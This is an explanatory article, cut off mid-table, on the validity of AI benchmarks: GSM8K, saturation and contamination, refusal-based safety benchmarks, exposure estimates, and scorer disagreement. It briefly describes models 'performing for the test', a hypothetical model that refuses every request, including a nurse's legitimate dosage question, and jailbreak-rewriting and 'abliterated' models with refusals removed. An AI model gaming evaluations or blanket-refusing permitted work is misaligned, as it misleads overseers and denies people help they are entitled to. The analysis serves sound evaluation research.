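# Benchmark validity as a safety concern: how misleading evaluation scores misdirect AI development and hide deployment risks

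## What benchmarks are and which decisions rest on them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to decide whether a new method works, and regulators have begun to rely on them to sort models by risk. All of these uses assume that the score is evidence for what people say about the model, a property that psychologists call construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and found that only 53.4% of the papers introducing them presented any evidence of construct validity. Such evidence matters more for a benchmark that measures honesty, or willingness to help build a weapon, than for one that tests recognition of dogs in photographs, because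 a mistaken score for honesty or weapons assistance can lead to harm.

### The parts of a benchmark

The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a horizontal groove used as a reference point for measuring elevations. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines an AI benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that a research community adopts as a shared framework for comparing models.

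The smallest part of a benchmark is the item, a single question or problem, usually with a reference answer. A scorer marks the model's response to each item. The marks are combined into an aggregate score, most often a simple average, and a leaderboard ranks models by this score. Two models that both score 80% may fail entirely different fifths of the test but rank as equals. Readers also can't always tell a real lead from luck, since only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

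Capability benchmarks measure how well a model performs a task, such as writing code or answering science questions. Safety benchmarks measure its potential to cause harm. A common type of safety benchmark gives the model a list of harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) call capability benchmarks descriptive and safety benchmarks normative, meaning that a safety score includes a judgement about what counts as bad. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-5 beats the much older GPT-2 on coherence and knowledge, but an assessor may judge GPT-5 less safe because only GPT-5 can produce a weapon design. The judgement also depends on the user, since the same chemistry can help a student or a poisoner.

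Capability and safety benchmarks overlap in practice. A test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack measures a capability, but its purpose is to assess safety. Evaluators therefore distinguish it from a propensity test, which measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. *Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis covering dozens of models, found that many benchmarks labeled as safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability.

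### GSM8K, from phenomenon to claim

Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into four parts: a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon that the score is supposed to support. One of their examples is GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K), which OpenAI researchers released in 2021. It became one of the most popular tests of mathematical ability in language models.

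The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, which psychologists would call a construct because nobody can observe it directly. The benchmark therefore needs a task. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) hired people to write about 8,500 word problems and set 1,000 of them aside for the test. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and sixteen people share them equally. To find how many each person eats, the model must multiply 4 by 24 to get 96, then divide by 16 to get 6.

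The metric is exact match. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes a typical implementation, in which a short program picks out the last number in the model's response and compares it with the reference answer. If the reference answer is 6, a response that ends "so each person eats 6 cookies when 16 people share them" would be marked wrong, because its last number is 16. Such extraction errors occur, and some evaluators now add a second check to catch them.

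Errors in the other direction are harder to catch. A model can reach 6 by bad reasoning and earn full marks, as Cobbe and colleagues pointed out. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often this happens on a synthetic dataset related to GSM8K, in which a program can check every line of the working. They trained small models only on problems with valid solutions. On new problems no harder than the training set, right answers and valid working nearly always went together. On the hardest problems, well beyond the training range, 31.6% of the right answers came with invalid working, and more than half of the invalid solutions had flawless syntax and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. The models had 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the percentage is weak evidence about commercial systems. But the result shows that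 right answers can become a less reliable sign of valid working as problems get harder, and exact match checks only the answers.

The last step is to claim that the score shows some ability. Cobbe and colleagues made a fairly modest claim, calling the dataset "useful for probing the informal reasoning ability of large language models". Five years later, *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) still makes a claim of this sort, reporting the average exact-match score and presenting GSM8K as a test of numerical and multi-step reasoning. Strictly, the score is how often a model's final number was right on about a thousand school problems. It takes only a small inference to conclude that the model is good at school arithmetic problems, but a much larger one to conclude that it can reason. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid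 for the first conclusion and ask for more clarity about the second.

People often infer much more from a score than the test measured. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argued that researchers treat a few influential datasets as measures of general ability, although any dataset is finite and specific. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give the everyday example of LinkedIn's puzzle games, which tell quick players that they are smarter than 95% of CEOs.

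### Saturation, contamination and language-model scorers

A benchmark is saturated when nearly all the models under comparison score near the maximum, so the test no longer tells them apart. By early 2025 the leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K, and some developers had stopped reporting it. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found that the missing 5% was partly the fault of the models and partly the fault of the test. They report a 5% error rate in GSM8K's questions and answers, and an even higher share of questions too badly written to keep (26 out of 300). After removing the bad questions from GSM8K and fourteen other benchmarks, they still found real failures on simple tasks, which developers had dismissed as noise in the test.

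*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. That count is sensitive to how the index handles test size. To stop huge test sets from dominating the results, it treats a test of *n* items as if it had only √*n*. For a test of 1,000 items on which the best model scores 97% and the fifth-best 95%, the index is about 0.85 with this discount and below 0.01 without it. The discount changes the ordering of the benchmarks much less, so the finding that some are far more saturated than others is more reliable than the count of 29. Saturation is also not always a defect, because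 on a valid test it means that models have mastered the task.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. One way to detect this is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K and found that accuracy fell by up to 8% for some models and by little or nothing for the leading ones. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, instead kept the numbers and answers of existing problems and changed the story around them. All 14 models they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, scored between 2.6 and 6.8 percentage points lower. However, their procedure also filtered out many of the variants on which three reference models agreed. This tends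 to leave the harder ones, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. On this evidence, memorisation accounts for only a few points of a typical GSM8K score.

Exact match works only where there is one right answer. For essays, medical advice or replies to a dangerous request, the scorer is often a second language model. It grades each response against a rubric, which lists what a response must contain to earn each mark. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact match at least in part and 17.1% used a language model as scorer. Their sample ends in 2024, and the second share is probably larger now. A language model used as a scorer can make mistakes, so its marks need checking against human judgement on a sample of responses. These checks matter a good deal for safety, because there is no reference answer for harmlessness.

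### Who acts on the scores

For decades, researchers have used benchmarks to choose what to work on. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a 1987 speech-recognition test run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, exposed the weaknesses of the AI methods of the day and contributed to the loss of their funding. In 2012 a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, led the field to take up deep learning. GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, is a smaller and more current example. Vendrow and colleagues describe a pattern in which models first score below 50% on a benchmark, then improve until they level off around 90–95%, and researchers turn to something harder. By 2025 attention had moved from school arithmetic to graduate-level science, and few people had a reason to work on the remaining arithmetic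 errors.

Scores influence what developers train and how they present a release. Akhtar and colleagues counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Companies will pay for a good result. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising a score is expensive but the method is fairly clear, while knowing which score to raise is hard.

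Outside evaluators test models built by other organisations. In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that scores models on data that cannot have been in their training data, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Keeping test data secret protects against contamination but may not protect against saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, though only four of their 60 were private. Evaluators also rely on developers' own scores. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to compare early results with developer-reported scores or other published results and to investigate large discrepancies, because a badly configured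 copy of a model can score lower than the original.

Buyers usually see benchmark scores in reports written by others. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice asking for comments on the agency's draft evaluation guidelines, named procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the people who use such reports. Their needs can be narrow. A firm that wants a model to screen job applications may care most about not missing strong candidates or about filtering out weak ones, and a general leaderboard is unlikely to show which model is better at either task.

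Regulators use benchmark scores most formally. Eriksson and colleagues explain that, under the EU AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models are classified as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for their developers.

### Two arguments that flawed benchmarks are a safety problem

According to the misdirection argument, flawed benchmarks steer research and training toward the wrong goals. Researchers and developers work on whatever raises the score. If they can raise it without improving the property it is meant to measure, that property may stay the same or get worse.

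According to the false assurance argument, flawed benchmarks lead people to deploy unsafe models, because developers, buyers and regulators take a high score as evidence of safety even when the test has missed a fault. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) makes the related complaint that AI oversight relies on benchmarks that fail to capture how models "perform for the test".

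A misleading score misdirects development only if somebody optimises for it, whether by training a model toward it or by choosing research projects that will raise it. It can give false assurance to anyone who trusts it, even if nobody has optimised for it. A hospital could choose a model based on a test that no developer had ever heard of, and the test could still have missed the fault that later injures a patient. Conversely, a regulator who disregards a benchmark cannot be falsely reassured by it, but developers may still train toward it.

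## What it means for a score to be valid

Both arguments concern whether a score supports what people conclude from it. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about a construct, such as honesty. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits such as anxiety, because nobody could check an anxiety test against the anxiety itself.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test X that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. This correlation shows that X predicts sweating, but doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic ambition, because ambitious students may also sweat when they fail. Other correlations can help decide between these explanations. Suppose that X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity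 brothers' ratings of how tense the student is and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety is then the better explanation, because a test of ambition should correlate with career aims.

### The main forms of validity

Later psychologists called the agreement with the established anxiety scale convergent evidence, and the lack of correlation with career aims discriminant evidence. Five kinds of evidence come up most often in work on AI benchmarks.

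| Form | Question | Example of a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the whole construct? | A harmlessness test includes requests about fraud and self-harm as well as weapons. |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with other measures of the same construct? | Models that rank high on one honesty benchmark also rank high on another. |
| Discriminant | Do scores stay apart from measures of other constructs? | Honesty scores do not simply rise with coding ability. |
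| Predictive | Do scores forecast a later outcome? | Models that refuse more harmful requests in the test cause fewer incidents after release. |
| External | Do results hold outside the test? | A model that refuses a request in English also refuses it in Swahili. |

Researchers classify these forms of validity differently. Bean and colleagues treat construct validity as the overarching concept and the other forms as ways to assess it. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, list it as one of five forms, alongside content, criterion (which includes predictive), external and consequential validity. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using a test. *Measurement to Meaning* gives the example of whether an emphasis on olympiad mathematics would narrow AI research at the expense of other reasoning skills, which is a version of the argument that evaluation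 scores can misdirect AI development.

Convergent evidence is easier to get for language models than for people, and therefore weaker. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so two benchmarks can agree merely because both track model size. Kearns (2025) studied this problem in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using results from a public leaderboard. Kearns applied factor analysis, which psychologists often use to look for a few hidden abilities behind many test scores, and the dominant "ability" appeared to be a stand-in for model size. A statistical model that treated size as a cause of ability, and ability as an imperfectly measured cause of scores, fitted the data better. Agreement between two honesty benchmarks across small and large models is therefore weak evidence that they measure honesty until someone has checked that they also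 agree among models of similar size.

### Reliability, contamination and sampling error

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. A scorer that always gives longer answers higher marks may be perfectly reliable, but its marks are poor evidence of quality. Contamination and sampling error are also separate from validity, although people often group them all as "problems with benchmarks".

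Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, show how far a benchmark can get without any theory of what it measures. Suppose that model *f* answers *n* test items, where *xᵢ* is an item, *yᵢ* is its reference answer and the penalty ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The observed error is the average penalty on the test:

R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

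The tester wants to know the expected error, which is the average penalty on all the items that might have been in the test:

R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)]

The observed error is a good estimate of the expected error if the test items are independent of the model, are drawn independently and at random from a single population, and are numerous enough. Contamination violates the first condition, and picking whatever questions are easiest to find violates the second. Sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of items, shrinks as the test grows. For a model that gets 95% of its answers right, the margin of error is about 4.3 percentage points with 100 items and about 1.4 with 1,000.

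Freiesleben and Zezulka call these conditions internal validity. A benchmark that meets all of them supports only the conclusion that the model would do about as well on more questions from the same population. It doesn't establish whether success on those questions amounts to reasoning or harmlessness. Contamination weakens the case that a test measures the intended construct, but a test without contamination can still be invalid. Kearns notes that users care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

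### A model that refuses every request

A model that politely refuses every message would score 100% on a test that gives it 200 harmful requests and counts the refusals. The score would be the same if the test were repeated or included more harmful requests, and it would not be the result of memorising the test.

The score is good evidence that the model refuses harmful requests like those in the test. If the 200 requests are a fair sample of the harmful requests people make, the score is also good evidence that the model will seldom help anyone do harm. Both conclusions are true of this model, so the test has some value.

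The score is no evidence that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because a model with excellent judgement would also refuse all 200 and get the same score. To distinguish the two models, the tester could add 200 harmless requests and count helping as correct. The model with judgement would then score close to 400 out of 400. The model that refuses everything would score 200, the same as a model that complied with everything and about the same as one that chose at random. In the table's terms, the original test lacked discriminant validity because it could not distinguish judgement from blanket refusal.

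Whether the score shows that the model is *safe* depends on what "safe" means. This model is safe if the word means only that it never gives dangerous help, but not if a safe model must also help a nurse who asks about the maximum dose of a drug. In a hospital, its refusals could injure someone. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same difficulty with aggressiveness. If one psychologist uses the word only for open assault and another also includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it doesn't. Collecting more scores can't settle whether a test measures safety when people disagree about what safety includes.

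### Validity of an interpretation or of a test

The example of the refusing model suggests that a score can be valid evidence for some claims and not for others. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." On their account, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws that link it to other constructs and to things people can observe. A theory of anxiety, for instance, predicts who will sweat and when. Each such prediction that testers confirm makes the interpretation of the score more credible. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the design of the experiment.

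The psychometricians Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed this view further. Messick brought the other forms of validity together under construct validity and counted the consequences of using a test among them. Kane treated validation as an argument from the score to a conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt this approach to machine learning and write the argument as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models, A stands for additional assumptions and I is the inference that somebody wants to draw. The evaluator states the inference, lists the assumptions that it needs, collects evidence for and against them, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. For the refusing model, M is a 100% refusal rate. To infer that the model has good judgement, the evaluator must assume that it helps with harmless requests. That assumption is false, and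 one harmless request would be enough to expose it.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject this approach. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. On this view, validity is a fact about the test and the world, regardless of what anyone believes or has shown, so researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it correlates with other attributes.

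The two accounts often lead to the same conclusion about a benchmark. If models differ on a refusal test only because some are more reluctant in general, the test is not a valid measure of judgement on either account. The accounts lead to different conclusions in at least two situations.

Suppose a company releases an honesty benchmark without evidence that it measures honesty, but differences in honesty do cause the differences in its scores. Borsboom and colleagues would call the benchmark valid, even though nobody knows yet that it is. Under the interpretation account, nobody is justified in reading the scores as measures of honesty until there is evidence to support that reading.

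The other situation involves a composite, such as a "trustworthiness" score that averages a model's factual accuracy, refusals and politeness. If no single attribute underlies all three, Borsboom and colleagues would deny that the benchmark measures trustworthiness, because no such attribute exists to cause the scores. A defender of the interpretation account could accept the score as a summary of three behaviours, or as a guide to a purchase, if evidence supported that use. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 61.2% defined their phenomenon as a composite, though the parts of a composite may still have a common cause.

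For someone who must decide whether to release or approve a model, the interpretation account is more useful. A regulator can judge a test's validity only from evidence, and an unproven test gives no grounds for a decision even if it happens to be a good one. But the causal account gives a useful reason not to rely on correlations alone, particularly for language models, where size produces so many of them. The two accounts also differ less in practice than in philosophy. Cronbach and Meehl themselves recommended watching how people arrive at their answers. If students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores don't mean what the tester supposed. An evaluator can likewise examine how a model arrives at its answers, both right and wrong.

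### Matching the claim to the evidence

Salaudeen and colleagues turn the interpretation account into a procedure for AI evaluation. The evaluator starts with the claim and asks whether it is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct. If it is about a criterion, the evaluator then asks whether the test measured that criterion or a different one. The further the claim is from what the test measured, the more evidence it needs.

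Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. An evaluator might claim that a model can answer questions of this kind. The test measures that directly, so the evaluator mainly needs to check that the questions cover the three subjects (content validity) and that the result holds in other settings (external validity). A bolder claim is that the model would do well on other scientific questions or in a PhD qualifying exam. Supporting this claim requires evidence that GPQA scores predict those other results. The paper that introduced GPQA compares models with human experts but offers no such evidence.

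The boldest claim is that the model can reason. To support it, an evaluator needs evidence that GPQA scores agree with other measures of reasoning and that they reflect more than specialist knowledge and memory. Salaudeen and colleagues found the first kind of evidence missing and the second uncertain. They also trace a longer chain of inference from GPQA scores to scientific reasoning, then to medical reasoning, and then to accurate diagnosis. Each step needs its own evidence, and a hospital that relied on the whole chain would be exposed to a failure in any step.

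*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reduces the procedure to three questions for policymakers: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? The brief applies these questions to claims about capability, but they work equally well for claims about safety. If a developer says that the refusing model is safe for hospital use but has tested only its response to harmful requests, the claim and the test do not match.

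This procedure starts from an existing score and works out what it can support. Wallach and colleagues (2025) start from the concept and work down to a score, following the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. They distinguish four levels. For harmlessness, these might look as follows:

1. The *background concept* is the loose collection of things that people mean by "harmless".
2. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition, such as "does not give practical help to someone who intends to injure others".
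3. The *measurement instrument* is the benchmark itself, with its requests, rubric and scorer.
4. The *measurement* is the reported score, such as a 97% refusal rate.

Each step can go wrong. The definition may leave out part of what people care about, the requests may not fit the definition, and the scorer may misjudge the replies. As Salaudeen and colleagues report, Wallach and colleagues criticise machine-learning researchers for building tests without first settling on a definition. Without an explicit definition, critics of the refusing model's perfect score can only say that it seems wrong. They can't say whether they object to the definition, because it ignores the harm done by refusing, or to the test, because it doesn't fit the definition.

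Starting from the concept is the better way to design a new benchmark. But buyers and regulators mostly deal with existing benchmarks, and for them the procedure of Salaudeen and colleagues is more practical, because it can identify a modest claim that an imperfect test still supports. The procedure depends on people accepting that modest claim, though, and a developer with a high GPQA score has an obvious reason to prefer a bolder one.

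### What benchmark papers report

The review by Bean and colleagues is the best available evidence on how often benchmark designers take these steps. The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with a small language model, GPT-4o mini, left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

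Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the phenomenon had several competing definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that was both explicit and widely agreed. Benchmarks for alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, often lacked such a definition, and the reviewers cite "harmlessness" as an example.

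Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% relied entirely on artificial ones. Easily obtained data supplied all the items in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the items in another 27.0%. Choosing items this way makes it harder to argue that they represent a larger set of tasks.

Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented evidence of construct validity, by a loose standard that included authors' suggestions that their design better captured users' intentions. Fewer (35.2%) compared their results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, which provides some convergent evidence, and 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting, which bears on external validity.

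These numbers are approximate, even though they are reported to one decimal place. Two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 across 30 questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. A difference of a few percentage points between two findings therefore means little. But the share of papers that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests was 16.0%, and disagreement of this size is very unlikely to mean that a majority did.

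The choice of papers is a more serious limit for questions of safety. The review covers only conference papers and ends in 2024, so it leaves out many of the tests that AI companies build and run themselves, which may be better or worse. The review also counts the evidence that authors reported, which Borsboom and colleagues' view separates from counting valid benchmarks. Some of the 46.6% that offered no evidence may measure exactly what their authors intended, but users have no way to know which ones do.

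### When prediction is enough

Cronbach and Meehl accept that, for some uses, a score only needs to predict what people care about. An employer who doesn't care whether workers can arrange blocks may still reasonably use a block test if it predicts how well they do the job. Salaudeen and colleagues make a similar allowance for AI. If scores on olympiad problems reliably predict scores on textbook algebra, people can use the first to forecast the second, even if nobody can say whether the common factor is "mathematical reasoning" or "pattern recognition".

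The objection is right when someone can observe the outcome, has checked the prediction against it, and will use the score in similar conditions. For example, a company might choose a new customer-service chatbot every few months. If one benchmark has accurately predicted the number of complaints about its last 20 chatbots, the company can sensibly use it to choose the next one, and a theory of helpfulness would add little. Similarly, a refusal test could be good enough for a firm that only wants to know how often a model will refuse a familiar kind of request.

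A test's record of predicting behaviour is not enough when conditions change. Cronbach and Meehl describe a counsellor who must predict how a client will behave in a situation where nobody has measured how test scores correlate with behaviour. The counsellor has to reason from a general idea of anxiety to what an anxious person would do there. People who assess a new AI model are often in the same position, because the model may have abilities, tools or users that earlier models lacked. Training can also break a correlation that used to hold. Cronbach and Meehl note that if coaching raises pupils' test scores but does not improve their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. If developers train a model on the form of a refusal test, the model's score may likewise stop predicting how it behaves elsewhere.

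For the gravest risks, there may be no outcome data to check scores against. Evaluators cannot, for example, correlate a benchmark with the number of engineered pandemics that past models have caused. They must instead infer an ability or disposition from the score, and from that, what the model might do. This reasoning relies on a construct, so it needs the kinds of evidence that nearly half of the papers in the review by Bean and colleagues did not provide.

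## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Most published safety benchmarks measure something narrower than safety, typically how often a model refuses requests that researchers already recognise as harmful. Work from 2026 suggests that many measure even this imperfectly, because their scores depend heavily on the scorer and often mix several traits. The evidence comes mainly from one team that classified the designs of 210 benchmarks, another that swapped parts among five benchmarks, and a third that tested whether scores on a popular refusal test reflect a single trait.

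### The designs of 210 benchmarks

Yu and colleagues searched conference proceedings and a preprint library for papers with "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy" in the title or abstract. They discarded papers that did not introduce a safety benchmark and coded the rest in batches. They found no new kinds of design after 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to be sure.

They first sorted the benchmarks by the kind of risk each one tests. Most of the 210 (170, or 81%) test documented risks with prompts chosen in advance, such as a standard list of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already expect, for instance by automatically rewriting old jailbreaks until one works. Five cover problems familiar in machine learning but seldom treated as safety problems, such as failure on data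 unlike the training data. Only two could reveal behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

The 81% is partly unavoidable, because a fixed set of tasks can hardly include a failure that nobody has thought of. A benchmark can still be useful, just as a crash test is useful even if it omits kinds of accidents that have never happened. The mistake is to treat a good score as evidence of safety in general. Designers could discourage this by listing what their tests leave out, but only 34% documented such blind spots. Conversation is a common one, because 68% of the benchmarks test only isolated messages, whereas a real user can work up to a harmful request over many turns.

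Safety engineers usually describe a risk by its likelihood and severity, but 79% of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of responses that pass or fail. A crude insult and a usable weapon design can therefore each count as one failure. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on the designers' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

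Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative. Two of them practised on ten benchmarks and compared notes. The team then divided up the whole set, and a second author checked each assignment. Checking someone else's answer tends to produce more agreement than coding independently. The sample is also not random, so the percentages may not hold for all safety benchmarks. These problems could shift a figure by several percentage points, but they could hardly turn the 14 benchmarks with justified severity levels into a majority.

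### From refusal rates to exposure

A pass rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The result is an estimate of how often a user's message would both ask for harmful content and get past the model's refusals. The refusal rates came from *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 5,694 risky prompts based on government regulations and company policies. The estimate of how common harmful requests are used *WildChat* (2024), a collection of over a million real chatbot conversations in which an automated OpenAI filter had flagged various kinds of content.

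The paper's main example is Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, but the table that presents it contains an error. For violence, the table gives a refusal rate of 0.806, a prevalence of 7.9 in 1,000 and an exposure of 11.5 in 1,000. Multiplying the share of requests not refused, 0.194, by the prevalence gives only about 1.5 in 1,000. For sexual content, the table gives 0.848, 59.3 in 1,000 and 1.2 in 1,000, but the same calculation gives about 9.0 in 1,000. The paper's appendix lists the two refusal rates the other way round, and with those rates the formula yields the printed exposures, but for the opposite categories. The main table therefore probably has the two categories' refusal rates and exposures swapped, but not their prevalences.

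The next table uses the appendix's refusal rates for Haiku and for Mistral Instruct v0.3, a small open model. Prevalence and exposure are per 1,000 messages.

| Category | Prevalence | Haiku: not refused | Haiku: exposure | Mistral: not refused | Mistral: exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.5 | 2.2% | 0.01 | 55.6% | 0.3 |
| Hate | 1.4 | 4.9% | 0.07 | 47.0% | 0.7 |
| Violence | 7.9 | 15.2% | 1.2 | 80.1% | 6.3 |
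| Sexual content | 59.3 | 19.4% | 11.5 | 58.0% | 34.4 |

Violence is Mistral's worst category by refusal rate, but sexual content is worst by a factor of more than five when measured by exposure, which accounts for prevalence. The main table's printed inputs would produce the same reversal for Haiku. With the appendix's rates, however, sexual content is Haiku's worst category on both measures, and accounting for prevalence increases its lead over violence from about 1.3-fold to nearly tenfold. Among the appendix's 20 models, violence has the lowest refusal rate of the four categories for nine, while sexual content has the highest exposure for all 20.

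Prevalence can also change which model looks safer. Yu and colleagues write that their correction preserves the ranking of models, but it does so only within a category. Averaged over the four categories, Claude 3 Opus refuses slightly more often than the small version of Llama 3 (85% against 83%). But its exposures add up to about 20 in 1,000, against 14 for Llama, because it refuses fewer of the sexual requests that dominate the total.

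These numbers are rough. WildChat's users were anonymous and disproportionately technical, and its creators warn that anonymity may have attracted more toxic conversations than usual. The filter may define sexual content differently from the benchmark. Zeng and colleagues also count a response as a refusal only if it earns full marks, so "not refused" includes vague, unhelpful answers. For Mistral, though, the reversal would hold even if the ratio of sexual to violent content were overestimated fivefold.

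A more basic gap is that the formula doesn't account for severity. Weighted by exposure, self-harm almost disappears from Haiku's record, at about one message in 90,000, but a single bad answer to a suicidal teenager could matter more than a great many explicit stories. Self-harm would add as much as sexual content to Haiku's total if each self-harm failure counted about 1,000 times as much as a sexual content failure, and the formula gives no basis for deciding whether it should.

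Yu and colleagues try to include severity for copyright violations, where court awards give harm a dollar value. They estimate what violations by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users by multiplying a 0.6% failure rate on a benchmark, a 1% share of jailbreak prompts among real queries, a 0.2% chance of legal action, 3.65 million queries a year and a typical award of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. Some inputs are stand-ins. The 1%, for example, covers jailbreaks of every kind because no figure existed for copyright alone. The $31,591 is the middle of a very skewed distribution, so the average award is probably much higher. The calculation still shows which facts are needed to turn a benchmark score into an expected loss, and most of those facts have no comparable source for self-harm or weapons advice.

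Exposure depends on how much people use a product as well as on the model. In a trial benchmark about US teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol in conversations about suicide attempts was about 14 times that from Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5. Both models fell short of the standard for a good answer 12.5% of the time. The harm estimates differ mainly because Yu and colleagues assigned 59% of the relevant use to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude. The comparison would help a regulator decide where to look first, but not a parent choosing between the two models.

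### The same answers under five scorers

Every refusal rate depends on what its scorer counts as a refusal. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested how much this matters. They chose five benchmarks that might be expected to measure much the same thing, because their harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. They then separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer, which consists of the judging model and its instructions, rubric and scale.

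Thirteen open models answered every prompt once. Four were standard chat models, such as Llama 3.1 8B. Three were "abliterated" versions, modified to remove the tendency to refuse. Six were popular versions that had been trained further, some for finance or medicine. All five scorers then marked the same saved answers, so any difference between two scorers on one set of prompts came from the scoring. This gave 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer.

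The scorers disagreed widely. This table shows the average score each gave on its own benchmark's prompts and the share of answers it marked unsafe on prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What it looks for | Average on its own prompts | Unsafe on ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer | 0.211 | about 0.45 |
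| HarmEval | An ethical concern | 0.568 | about 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | Help that violates a policy | 2.5 on a scale of 1 to 5 | about 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful detail | 0.201 | about 0.12 |

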